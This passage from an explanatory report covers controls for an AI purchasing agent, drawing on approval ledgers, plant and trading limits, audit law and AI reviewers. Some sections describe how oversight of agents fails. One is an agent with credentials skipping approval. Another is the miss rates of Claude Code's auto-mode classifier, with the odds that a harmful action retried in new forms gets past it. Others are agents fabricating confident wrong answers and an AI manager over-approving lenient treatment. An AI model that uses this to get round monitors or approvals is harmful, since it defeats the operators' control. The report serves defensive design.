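The adapter sends an order only after checking that four conditions hold. The process must have followed a path that the approval covers. The decision must belong to the policy version and records fixed at the start. The order must match the stored hash. If the system reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule, doing so must have been valid.

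Suppose the purchaser corrects an order from 500 boxes to 42. The ledger then holds hashes of the original order, the correction and the result, and the adapter will send only the result. If the agent later changes the delivery date, the hash no longer matches and the approval is void. The adapter can use each approval only once per transaction. If the connection fails while the adapter is sending the order, it retries with the same identifying key so that the receiving system can recognise a duplicate, if that system supports such keys.

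Keeping the credential away from the agent matters most, because an agent that has it can skip the approval. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's own credentials. Similarly, an agent that logs in to the ERP system as the purchaser would have all the purchaser's permissions. A company can instead issue the adapter a short-lived key for one specific order, or block the agent's network access to suppliers. Like any checkpoint, these measures work only if they cover every route to the supplier.

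The hash protects the order from unapproved changes, but the evidence behind the approval can still go out of date. If a customer cancels the June pumps on Tuesday, Monday's approval of 504 seals still meets all four conditions. The pump maker would need to add an expiry rule, such as one that ends an approval when a new planning run changes the required quantity. The hash should also leave out minor fields such as delivery notes, so that correcting a typing error in one doesn't send the order back for review.

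The design alone would not have stopped the Revlon payment either, because the bank's software carried out exactly the entry that three people had approved. It would have helped if the three had approved an amount, $7.8 million, and the adapter had compared that amount with the sum about to leave the bank.

### How far the tests go

Bindschaedler and colleagues first tested the plan-checking program on 999 artificial plans. Some lacked an approval, had the wrong kind, or had one on only some of the paths. The program accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. The researchers then rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past human decisions about code changes, translated articles and writing suggestions. The recalculated hashes matched in all 252,386 cases where the data included the content.

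These tests check whether the software does what its designers intended. They do not show whether a determined agent could get around the adapter, and the researchers did not compare the design with an approval process in use. A complete record also does not show that the reviewer made the right decision. The design handles only one reviewer per approval, whereas the pump maker might want two for a €240,000 order.

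The results on reusing decisions are more informative for purchasing. Under a strict rule that allowed reuse only in matching cases, people could have skipped 0.9% of code reviews, 17% of translation reviews and 72% of decisions on writing suggestions. But in about 38% of the writing decisions they would have skipped, the person had decided differently from the earlier case.

A looser rule that let short, low-risk translations through unreviewed did worse. In roughly 63% of the additional cases it skipped, the outcome differed from the human reviewer's decision. Some of those differences may have been matters of taste, so the 63% is not an error rate. Still, a rule such as "approve anything like last month's order" needs to be tested on past orders, just as a new trigger does. The ledger makes this easier because it records which rule led to each decision.

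### Who may approve

Separation of duties means dividing a transaction so that no single person controls all of it. In purchasing, companies commonly have different people request goods, approve the order, record the delivery, pay the invoice and maintain the list of suppliers. The main purpose is to prevent fraud, since someone who could do all five could invent a supplier and pay it. A second person may also notice an honest mistake.

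Agents can undo this separation without anyone deciding to. An agent that reads the supplier's email, changes the order, updates the box size in the master data and records the delivery has more power than the company would give any single clerk. And if a purchaser tells an agent to buy seals and then approves the agent's order, the log lists two names even though only one person was involved.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Singapore's 2026 guidance for companies that use agents recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a supervising user or agent. The pump maker could then treat the agent's actions as the supervisor's when it checks for conflicts, so someone other than the supervisor has to approve the order. The agent should also be unable to change approval limits, unit conversions or the list of reviewers.

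Citibank separated duties on the Revlon payment among three people at two companies. This would have made it harder for one of them to steal the money, but it did not catch the error because all three shared a wrong belief about the software. A fourth person with the same training would probably not have helped. Reviewers are more useful when they work from different information. For example, one could compare the seal order with the plan while another looks only at the total and the supplier's terms. In London, the same trader entered and confirmed the sale. A colleague who had not just typed "58 million" might have reacted differently to $196 billion.

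### What the law and official guidance require

The Securities Exchange Act requires companies listed in the United States to have accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". A written policy can provide general authorization, so the act does not require a person to approve each order. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an auditor has to give an opinion on it.

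These controls are meant to keep the accounts accurate. If the pump maker orders 6,000 seals by mistake but records them correctly, its accounts are still accurate, although it may later have to write down the value of the surplus. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that a company's approvals catch wrong orders.

Audit practice is a better guide to what to record. In 2013 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees US auditors, warned them that a sign-off alone is little or no evidence that a review was effective. An auditor needs to know what the reviewer examined, what would have counted as a discrepancy, and what the reviewer did about any they found. A ledger like the one Bindschaedler and colleagues propose would preserve the evidence and the way the software displayed it. In the London case, a log reading "trader overrode soft warnings" would not have shown that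 693 of the 711 warnings were out of sight.

The British regulators blamed the firm's controls for the London sale, although the immediate cause was one person's typing error. The fines totalled £61.6 million after discounts for settling. The PRA found that the firm had tested its systems one at a time but had not followed an order through all of them. These rules cover financial trading, but the pump maker could easily run such a test by sending a deliberately wrong order through each step, from the supplier's email to the last step before release.

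Singapore's framework, which its digital ministry (MDDI) announced in January 2026, applies to agents more directly but is guidance rather than law. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists four tasks for companies: limit what agents can do, define the important checkpoints that need human approval, apply technical controls such as testing, and inform and train users. It also warns of automation bias and describes people as ultimately accountable. According to Mayer Brown, companies should divide responsibility clearly among their own teams, settle it with outside parties by contract, and audit human oversight regularly. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update in May added best practices and case studies, including on automation bias and on agents from outside suppliers.

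Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Companies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under certain EU safety laws.

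Ordinary planning and purchasing systems are mostly outside Article 14. The list of sensitive uses includes recruitment, credit scoring of individuals and law enforcement, but not ordering parts or scheduling production. A conventional MRP calculation probably isn't AI under the act, because it only follows rules that people wrote. But some uses close to planning are on the list, including software that assigns work according to employees' individual behaviour or personal traits, and AI that serves as a safety component in supplying water, gas or electricity. If the pump maker's agent orders seals and also assigns shifts based on each worker's past performance, Article 14 would probably apply because of the shifts.

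## Automatic limits in industrial control and trading software

Oil refineries and trading firms have let software act without case-by-case approval for many years. Refinery software adjusts many connected settings at once, and trading software sends orders faster than anyone could read them, so people in both fields set limits on the software in advance. Planners can borrow many of these limits, but some depend on fast feedback that a purchasing department doesn't get.

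### Optimising a plant in real time

Real-time optimisation (RTO) software repeatedly calculates the most profitable way to run a plant, such as the best temperatures and flow rates for distilling crude oil. It passes these targets to controllers, which adjust the valves. Câmara, Quelhas and Pinto (2016), in *Performance Evaluation of Real Industrial RTO Systems*, studied two Brazilian refineries and report that distillation units typically wait at least 30 minutes to two hours between runs. With the change test described below, a run has five steps:

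1. Wait for steady operation. The model describes a plant whose conditions are not changing, so readings from a transition would mislead it.
2. Reconcile the measurements. If sensors show 100 tonnes an hour entering a vessel and 98 leaving, the software adjusts the readings until they balance, and changes the least precise ones most.
3. Update the model to fit the readings, for example by lowering the estimated efficiency of a heat exchanger.
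4. Compute the targets that maximise profit within limits on safety, capacity and product quality.
5. Test whether the new targets differ from the current ones by more than noise would explain.

The last step is the "results analysis" that Miletic and Marlin (1998) proposed in *Online Statistical Results Analysis in Real-Time Operations Optimization*. Sensor noise passes through the calculation into the targets, so the "best" settings move a little in every run even if nothing has happened in the plant. For a single target, the software makes the change only if:

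(new target − current target)² ÷ σ² > limit

Here σ is the standard deviation of the target due to noise alone. With a limit of 3.84, noise alone would pass the test about one time in 20. If σ is 2°C, the software ignores a rise from 350°C to 353°C but acts on a rise to 355°C. With several targets, a covariance matrix replaces σ², because noise can move the targets together. In Miletic and Marlin's case studies, making fewer changes increased profit.

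Data from one of the Brazilian refineries suggest why such a test is useful. In three months the software started 1,000 runs, but it fitted the model to the readings in only 59.7% of them. Its estimates of the crude oil's properties often jumped by as much as 20% between runs about an hour and a half apart, although the refinery changed its crude only about once a week. The median predicted gain in profit was 0.01%, which is hard to tell from noise, and at the next run the model typically calculated a lower profit than it had forecast. The same imperfect model produced all these profit figures, so they don't show what the refinery actually earned.

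The results of the check for steady operation depended heavily on users' settings. Over 23 days, a standard statistical test found each of eight readings steady at most 7% of the time. With the users' tolerances added, the software found them steady 81% to 99.5% of the time. Câmara and colleagues don't say which version was right, because nobody knew the plant's true optimum.

The results of planning runs also change too often, so the pump maker could use a similar test. If noise in the forecast typically moves the seal order by 40 pieces, the software would ignore a change from 500 to 560 but accept a change from 500 to 600. But a plant a few degrees from its best temperature usually loses only a little profit, whereas a company that ignores a real need for 60 more seals can't finish 30 pumps. The test is therefore safer for decreases, or for companies with safety stock, and it shouldn't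 apply to confirmed customer orders.

In *Results diagnosis for real-time process operations optimization*, Miletic and Marlin add a test that stops the software from using a model when the readings don't contain enough information to determine its estimates reliably. A planner could similarly decline to automate orders for a new pump that has only three weeks of sales data.

### How far a target may move

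A change test does not stop large errors. An order for 6,000 seals would pass because it differs from 500 by far more than noise. Plants therefore also limit how far a target can move in one run. *Move Moderation in Real-Time Optimization Systems* (Ronholm and Marlin) describes the usual practice as a small "trust region" around current conditions, combined with a minimum gain in profit. According to the paper, this practice can send the plant in a poor direction at first, or miss an important change if profit rises only slowly near the current settings.

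Their alternative weighs the profit from each move against its size. In simulations of a chemical reactor, it greatly reduced the number of large moves, mostly with little or no loss of profit. But when the model left out one of the reactor's three reactions, profit fell well short of the optimum because the change test kept the reactor at poor settings. Removing the test improved profit considerably.

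The equivalent in planning is a maximum change per planning run. With a limit of 20%, a wrong figure of 6,000 seals would raise the planned order from 500 to 600 in the first run and to 720 in the second, and the order would not reach 6,000 until the 14th run. With one run per working day, a planner has almost three weeks to notice the error.

If the agent sends the order after the first run, the pump maker gets 600 seals and its surplus is worth €4,000 instead of €220,000. But if the company needed 1,000, it would be 400 short. A plant can usually take the next step an hour later, while a second seal order takes four weeks to arrive. The software should therefore pass the blocked part of the increase to a planner without waiting for the next run.

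### Advisory mode, closed loop and independent shutdown

In advisory mode, real-time optimization (RTO) software shows its targets to an operator, who decides whether to apply them, much as a purchaser might approve every order. In closed-loop mode, the software sends the targets to the controllers itself, like an agent allowed to buy within limits.

In either mode, a hazardous plant has a separate safety system, with its own sensors and fixed rules. For example, it may shut off a furnace's fuel when the pressure gets too high. The optimiser can choose a target below that pressure, but it can't raise the shutdown limit or override the shutdown.

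A hard limit on purchases can be independent in the same way if the agent has no permission to change it. It also needs independent data, such as a box size from the supplier's catalogue, because a limit that relies on a wrong conversion factor would let the 500 boxes pass.

### AI agents in industrial software

Aramco and the automation company Yokogawa have put AI agents in closed-loop control of the unit that removes acid gases at a Saudi gas plant, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*. Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator, introduced them one part of the unit at a time, and left the plant's safety functions intact. In preliminary results, the unit used 10–15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases. These agents learned to control one process by trial and error, so their success is weak evidence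 about how a language model that reads suppliers' emails would perform.

Language-model agents mostly coordinate work and recommend actions, according to TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment*. Honeywell's control-room assistant, which also uses language models, warns operators of upcoming alarms, and the operators decide how to respond. In a pilot at a Texas refinery, it forecast five events an average of 12 minutes ahead, according to BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*.

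Vendors are preparing to give agents more authority. In April, Sight Machine (2026), which sells AI software to manufacturers, announced agents that start by making recommendations and can later be allowed by customers to control specific settings. In October, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced agents that would "recommend or initiate" corrective actions while staff kept control of critical decisions, according to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*. A purchasing department could also extend an agent's authority gradually, for instance by first letting it reorder seals, but not motors, on its own.

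In December, Emerson (2026) added an agent to its refinery planning software that can, under a planner's direction, create plans and help with decisions about buying crude oil. Of these products, it is the closest to the pump maker's agent, and it works in a part of the business where independent safety systems are less common. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners in several countries, notes that plants typically use predictive models close to the machinery and language models in business systems. A pressure sensor can't stop a bad purchase, so a company has to build an equivalent safeguard into its business systems.

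Limits on an agent's actions also don't help when it acts on wrong data. The Swedish research institute RISE let AI agents monitor a simulated timber kiln and request actions within preset limits. When a humidity sensor gradually drifted, none of the models identified the fault, no alarm went off and the timber was damaged, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn*. A wrong stock count could mislead a purchasing agent in the same way, even if every order stayed within its limits.

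### Trading limits and their planning equivalents

RTS 6, an EU technical standard for trading firms that use algorithms, requires several automatic controls (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016 supplementing Directive 2014/65/EU*, 2016). The table applies these controls to the pump maker, using invented limits.

| Control in RTS 6 | Effect in trading | Equivalent for seals |
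|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks or cancels orders outside a set price range | Block orders more than 10% away from the contract price of €40 |
| Maximum order value | Keeps out orders of unusually high value | Block orders above €30,000 |
| Maximum order volume | Keeps out orders of unusually large size | Block orders above 1,000 seals, counted in pieces |
| Message limit | Caps the number of new, changed and cancelled orders | Allow the agent three messages per supplier per day |
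| Repeated-execution throttle | Disables a strategy after a set number of executions until a designated person re-enables it | Stop the agent at its third seal order in 30 days until a named purchaser re-enables it |
| Kill function | Cancels all unexecuted orders at once | Hold unsent orders and withdraw those that suppliers have not confirmed |
| Reconciliation | Compares the firm's records with those of exchanges and brokers | Compare open orders with suppliers' confirmations every day |

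The throttle is the least familiar of these limits in purchasing. It limits the number of actions, whereas a cumulative purchasing cap limits the total spent. In the earlier example of an agent that places thirty orders of €9,000, a throttle of two seal orders in 30 days would stop the agent after €18,000, while the €30,000 cap on seals would let €27,000 through. The throttle doesn't limit the size of each order, so the pump maker also needs a maximum order size to block a single order for 500 boxes.

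RTS 6 also requires a trading firm to limit the number of securities, orders and markets involved before it starts using a new algorithm. The pump maker could similarly start a new agent with twenty parts and two suppliers. If a trading firm wants to send an order that its controls have blocked, the risk department has to verify it and a designated person has to authorise it. The exception is temporary and applies only to that trade. Likewise, a purchasing manager who needs one large order should release that order rather than raise the limit for every order.

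In the United States, the market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to reject orders that exceed preset total credit or capital thresholds, look wrong in price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that its controls comply. Brokers must keep the financial controls under their direct and exclusive control, so a customer can't loosen its own limits. A company that buys an agent from a software vendor could apply the same principle by keeping the spending limits in its own system.

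The rule also requires automated checks once any electronic system is involved in a trade, though an order that a broker receives by phone and trades on paper may need only manual checks, according to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). (The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates US securities markets.) SEC staff expect brokers to be able to explain why they chose each threshold.

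A warning is not enough if traders can dismiss it, as the Citigroup sale in London also showed. Cadwalader's *Broker-Dealer Settles FINRA Charges for Failure to Implement Risk Management Controls* describes a broker whose only protection against mistakes was a warning on orders above 10,000 shares, which staff could override without management review. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, charged the broker under the market access rule.

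### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had written new code for its order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The code replaced an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician installed the new code on only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

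On the eighth server, the flag now activated Power Peg. That function was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold all the shares the customer wanted. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted those shares and had not retested Power Peg, so the function did not stop sending orders.

Knight had time to prevent the loss. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

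Over the next 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff saw a large position building up in an internal account but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Knight had not connected the account's $2 million limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when volume was high.

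Staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The losses pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The $12 million settlement was the first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

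A maximum order size would probably not have helped, because the trades averaged only about 100 shares. Knight's price collar didn't cover these customer orders. An automatic limit on the total position would have worked much better. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working $2 million limit would have stopped the router almost at once.

The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. This check suits planning especially well because it catches both repeated orders and single large ones. The pump maker's software could add up everything the agent has ordered for June and compare the total with the plan. Thirty orders of 225 seals and one order for 500 boxes would both far exceed the planned 500 seals.

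Knight's repair attempt is a reason to stop a faulty system before diagnosing it. The SEC found that technical staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. A purchaser who finds one order in boxes should be able to block all of the agent's outgoing orders before looking for the cause. The repair should also cover more than the immediate fault. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could also send wrong orders.

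### Where the comparison fails

A plant's sensors show the effect of a new target within seconds or minutes, and RTS 6 requires alerts within five seconds of unexpected trading. The pump maker, however, may not discover a wrong seal order until the truck arrives four weeks later. With weekly planning runs, it will have made four more changes by then, and four increases of 20% would more than double the order. To be as cautious as a plant that measures the result of each step before taking the next, the pump maker would have to limit the total change over the four weeks to 20%, which allows less than 5% per run.

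Daily reconciliation with suppliers would reveal a mismatch between the agent's email and the ERP record within days, whereas three-way matching would reveal it only after delivery. Neither would reveal an order with the same error in both the email and the record.

Trading firms can also get rid of a mistake more easily. Trades settle through an exchange on standard terms, and a firm can usually sell unwanted shares quickly at a known price. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, while the pump maker would lose 60% on the seals it resold. Exchanges also report each trade immediately in a standard form, whereas a supplier may reply two days later by email.

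Stopping is also less safe in purchasing than in industrial control or trading. A plant's safety system can put the process into a safe state, and a trading firm that stops sending orders at least avoids adding to its losses. RTS 6 still requires trading firms to plan how they will manage outstanding orders and positions after a shutdown. The pump maker needs such a plan even more, because an agent that stops buying can cause a shortage. If the throttle disables the agent on 30 April, somebody still has to order the June seals by 4 May.

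## Software and AI models as reviewers

Hard limits stop orders that are too large or too frequent, whether or not the company needs the goods. Software can also judge whether an order is right, as a purchaser would. It can apply fixed validation rules, recalculate the order with an independent planning method, or have one AI model judge another's action. All three cost far less than a purchaser's time, but each misses different mistakes.

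### Rules, recalculation and a second model

A validation rule tests a record against a condition written in advance. For example, SAP's supply-network software has rules that all items in a purchase order must use the same currency and that the delivery date must not be in the past. The earlier trigger, which compares the number of pieces in each seal order with past orders, is also a validation rule. It would stop the order for 500 boxes because they contain twelve times the usual number of pieces.

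A company can't assume that its software has such a rule. SAP's *Purchase info record allows saving order unit not aligned with material master* confirms that users of its cloud ERP system can save a purchasing record without a warning when the unit doesn't match the part's master data. In another SAP product, a purchase order can be for a larger quantity than was requested without causing an error, according to SAP's *No error raised when Purchase order quantity is greater than purchase request*. MYOB's *Anomaly Detection* describes a function that flags totals far above or below the others in a list, but a technical specialist usually has to set it up.

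In a recalculation, the reviewer works out the order again and compares the two results. Under the June schedule, the pump maker needs 600 seals and has 100 in stock or on order, so an order for 6,000 is 5,500 too many. If both calculations used the same parts list, an error in it would make both wrong, so the second should use other data, such as a count of the seals workers took from the shelves over the past three months.

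In *Contract2Plan*, Agarwal (2026) uses rules and calculation to check the terms that a language model extracts from supplier contracts, such as minimum order quantities and lead times. Fixed code converts the units and blocks any term that has no supporting passage in the contract. A solver, a program that searches for the best plan within given constraints, then checks that at least one plan satisfies all the terms. Clauses with unclear exceptions go to a person. In 500 artificial cases, plans based on unchecked terms cost 5.4% more than the best plan on average, and 16.6% of them broke a minimum order quantity. The test did not measure how many misread terms the checks would find.

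An AI reviewer can judge text that no rule covers, such as whether a supplier's email confirms a price or only quotes one. But if it has only the email and the agent's order, it may well approve the order for 500 boxes, because the supplier does sell by the box and 500 is the number in the plan.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured a similar weakness by making agents' software tools fail on purpose. When a tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number 20% to 60% off, they treated it as a problem in 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong. Telling the agents to check each result made no difference. The six models were older and were doing the work rather than reviewing it, so a dedicated reviewer of late 2026 would probably do better.

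| Mistake | Rule comparing pieces with past orders | Recalculation from the pump schedule | AI model with the same email and record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 boxes instead of 500 pieces | Stops it | Stops it | May pass it |
| ERP system lists one piece per box | Passes it, unless a price rule applies | Stops it if the box size comes from the supplier's catalogue | Probably passes it |
| Parts list has three seals per pump | Passes it once 900 is the usual order | Stops it if the number per pump comes from the drawing | Probably passes it |
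| Agent accepts a price that the supplier only quoted | Passes it | Passes it | Probably stops it |

### Evidence from outside the record

The information a reviewer checks against can matter more than how strict the reviewer is. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested this on a simulated power grid, where software decides whether solar installations may export more electricity. The usual check compares each request with a model of the grid built from the utility's records. When those records listed one installation on the wrong phase (one of the grid's three circuits), the check approved 42% of unsafe requests.

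Adding four voltage readings from customers' meters cut this to 28%. The share fell to 12% when the software also applied part of the request first and compared the real effect with the predicted one. For a misreported voltage-regulator setting, the meter readings alone cut unsafe approvals from 14% to about 1%. Wrong phases were harder to catch partly because the meters' records had the same wrong labels.

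The extra checks also rejected 22% of safe requests when the records were correct, up from 3%, though Xia had chosen requests close to the safety limit. When Xia gave AI agents the full check as an optional tool, they used it in at least 93% of cases. Making the check compulsory did not reduce violations, because nearly all of them came from requests that it had wrongly passed.

For the seals, the box size in the supplier's catalogue is the equivalent of a meter reading. The equivalent of the trial is ordering one box and counting the seals or, more quickly, having the supplier confirm the total number of individual seals before it ships anything.

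An AI reviewer also benefits from checking work against the data itself rather than another model's account of the data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) added a monitor that compared agents' work with the structured output of their tools and sent the agents instructions on what to correct. The share of runs that ended in a confident wrong answer fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

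### JevAct: turning a policy into questions and code

*Think Before You Act* (October 2026) introduced JevAct, which combines fixed code with an AI judge. Before the agent starts work, a language model turns the company's written policy into three things for each kind of action: yes/no questions, a logical rule that combines the answers, and code that computes facts such as dates and totals from the records.

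Suppose the pump maker's policy says that an agent may change an order's unit only if the supplier has asked for it, and only if the quantity in pieces stays within 10% of the plan. The first condition becomes a question about the supplier's email. The second becomes code, which would multiply 500 boxes by 12 and report a violation. While the agent works, JevAct follows four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action.
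2. JevAct lets the action through if it neither changes a record nor ends the agent's attempt at the task.
3. Otherwise, the code tests the action against the records, and a "decision model" named Kev answers the questions. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less.
4. If the action passes, it runs. If not, JevAct discards it and tells the agent why, and the agent can try again.

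In JevAct, an agent can revise an action that changes a record up to twice. After two rejections in a row, the third proposal runs without a check. This keeps the agent from getting stuck during a benchmark, but it would be a bad rule for purchasing, where an order that has been rejected twice should go to a purchaser.

The tests compared the same agents with and without JevAct, by the share of tasks they solved in all three runs:

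| Benchmark | Tasks | Agents that improved | Average change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom support | 114 | 8 of 8 | +16.9 points | +6.1 to +41.2 |
| Airline bookings | 50 | 4 of 6 | +3.0 points | −4.0 to +10.0 |
| Calling software functions | 800 | 9 of 9 | +3.2 points | +0.1 to +9.6 |

The telecom result is less reliable than it looks, because the gain disappeared when a different language model played the customers.

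In a smaller test on the airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and one run per task, the full system raised success from 50% to 72%. The code alone reached 68% and the questions alone 57%. Sending every change back once without checking it did not improve success. But for another agent, sending changes back at random helped as much as the full system, so that agent seems to have benefited more from a second try than from having its changes checked.

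Kev cost an estimated $0.0017 per airline task, compared with $0.0231 when GPT-4.1 answered the same questions. These figures exclude the agent's costs and the one-time work of converting the policy.

JevAct's main limitation is that a policy covers what the agent may do, but not what a particular customer wanted. Of 101 wrong actions in the development data, 42 failed none of the questions. Kev's answers flagged 32 of the 101 wrong actions and 2 of 159 correct ones. If the pump maker's policy covered approved suppliers and spending limits but not the plan, an order for 500 boxes could satisfy every question.

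### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is the automated check in Claude Code that stopped 89% of dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it does not review file reads, file searches, or edits inside the project folder, which the user can reverse. It sends everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block the action.

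The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons through the case only if the first blocks it. In Anthropic's early tests, the first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%, a figure based on only 52 cases.

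According to Anthropic, the classifier is designed never to approve certain categories of action, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add their own categories. This is weaker than a hard limit because it depends on the classifier recognising that an action belongs to one of these categories.

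When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops the process if no user is present. The limit matters because the classifier could miss a harmful action on any retry. If an agent kept trying the same harmful action in different forms, and the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt, the chance that one got through before the third block would be 1 − 0.83³, or 43%.

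Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It also withholds the output of the agent's tools, because a web page or file could contain text meant to mislead the classifier. The classifier therefore can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. In purchasing, a classifier with this design would receive the instruction to buy the June seals and the order for 500 boxes, but not the plan or the supplier's email. The ERP system would need to send it figures directly rather than through the agent.

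In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. A purchaser's remark that the supplier now sells by the box could similarly pass for approval of an order for 500 boxes.

### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's shop experiment of spring 2025 had a second phase, with newer models and an AI manager named Seymour Cash. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the manager set sales targets and that financial decisions needed its approval. Anthropic added the manager partly to stop the shopkeeper from giving so much away.

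Discounts fell by about 80%, and the shopkeeper gave away half as many items. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, so some of the generosity continued in those forms. Anthropic notes that the manager and the shopkeeper ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. When an employee proposed fixing a price now for onions to be delivered in January, both were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

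Required procedures worked better. The shopkeeper had to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer, so it quoted higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. It could also always see what it had paid for each item. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, though Anthropic changed so many things during the experiment that nobody can say how much each contributed. People still confirmed every purchase, because the shopkeeper had no means of paying.

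The manager and the shopkeeper also chatted with each other, sometimes all night. A reviewer that spends hours talking with the agent it supervises is exposed to all of the agent's reasons, which auto mode is designed to avoid.

### How much a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer adds protection only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first one's. If each reviewer misses a share m of wrong orders, and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always coincide), the share that both miss is:

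m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of the flaws in a plan. If their misses are independent, both will miss about 4% of the flaws. If they miss exactly the same flaws, the pair still misses 20%, so the second reviewer catches nothing the first didn't.

AI models tend to share some of their errors, but not all. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers and compared their mistakes. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. At that correlation, two reviewers who each miss 20% of wrong orders would both miss 13%. Of the 20 wrong orders in every 100 that the first reviewer missed, the second would stop only 7, compared with 16 if their errors were independent.

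Adding more models helps less than it seems to. Ten smaller judges with an average correlation of only 0.21 provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. This partly explains why majority voting failed in the Beer Game.

Choosing a reviewer model from another company may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges accept wrong answers they would have given themselves, especially from models by the same provider. But in the newer tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different providers shared about as many errors as models from the same one. They shared far fewer with small open models, but those were much less accurate, and a mixed panel of eleven models did slightly worse by majority vote than the three leading models.

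A different kind of model may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with two decision models, Jev and Decider, at grading work against written criteria. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much. On the questions that Jev got wrong most confidently, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% if their errors had been independent. For Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%. Passing a cheap model's doubtful cases to a more expensive one therefore saved money but added little accuracy.

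A check written in fixed code can still share an AI model's errors if the same model wrote it. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that a model with a blind spot may leave a case out of its work and also write a test that doesn't cover it. Such checks can still help the model that wrote them, however. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote JevAct's telecom checks and, as an agent, also gained the most from them.

A reviewer probably gains more independence from using different evidence than from being a different model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this argument about programming: a separate reviewer may have read the same misleading documents as the code's author, so it should run its own tests. For the pump maker, a simple program that reads the supplier's catalogue would be a better second reviewer than a leading AI model that reads the agent's summary.

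### Replacing routine human review

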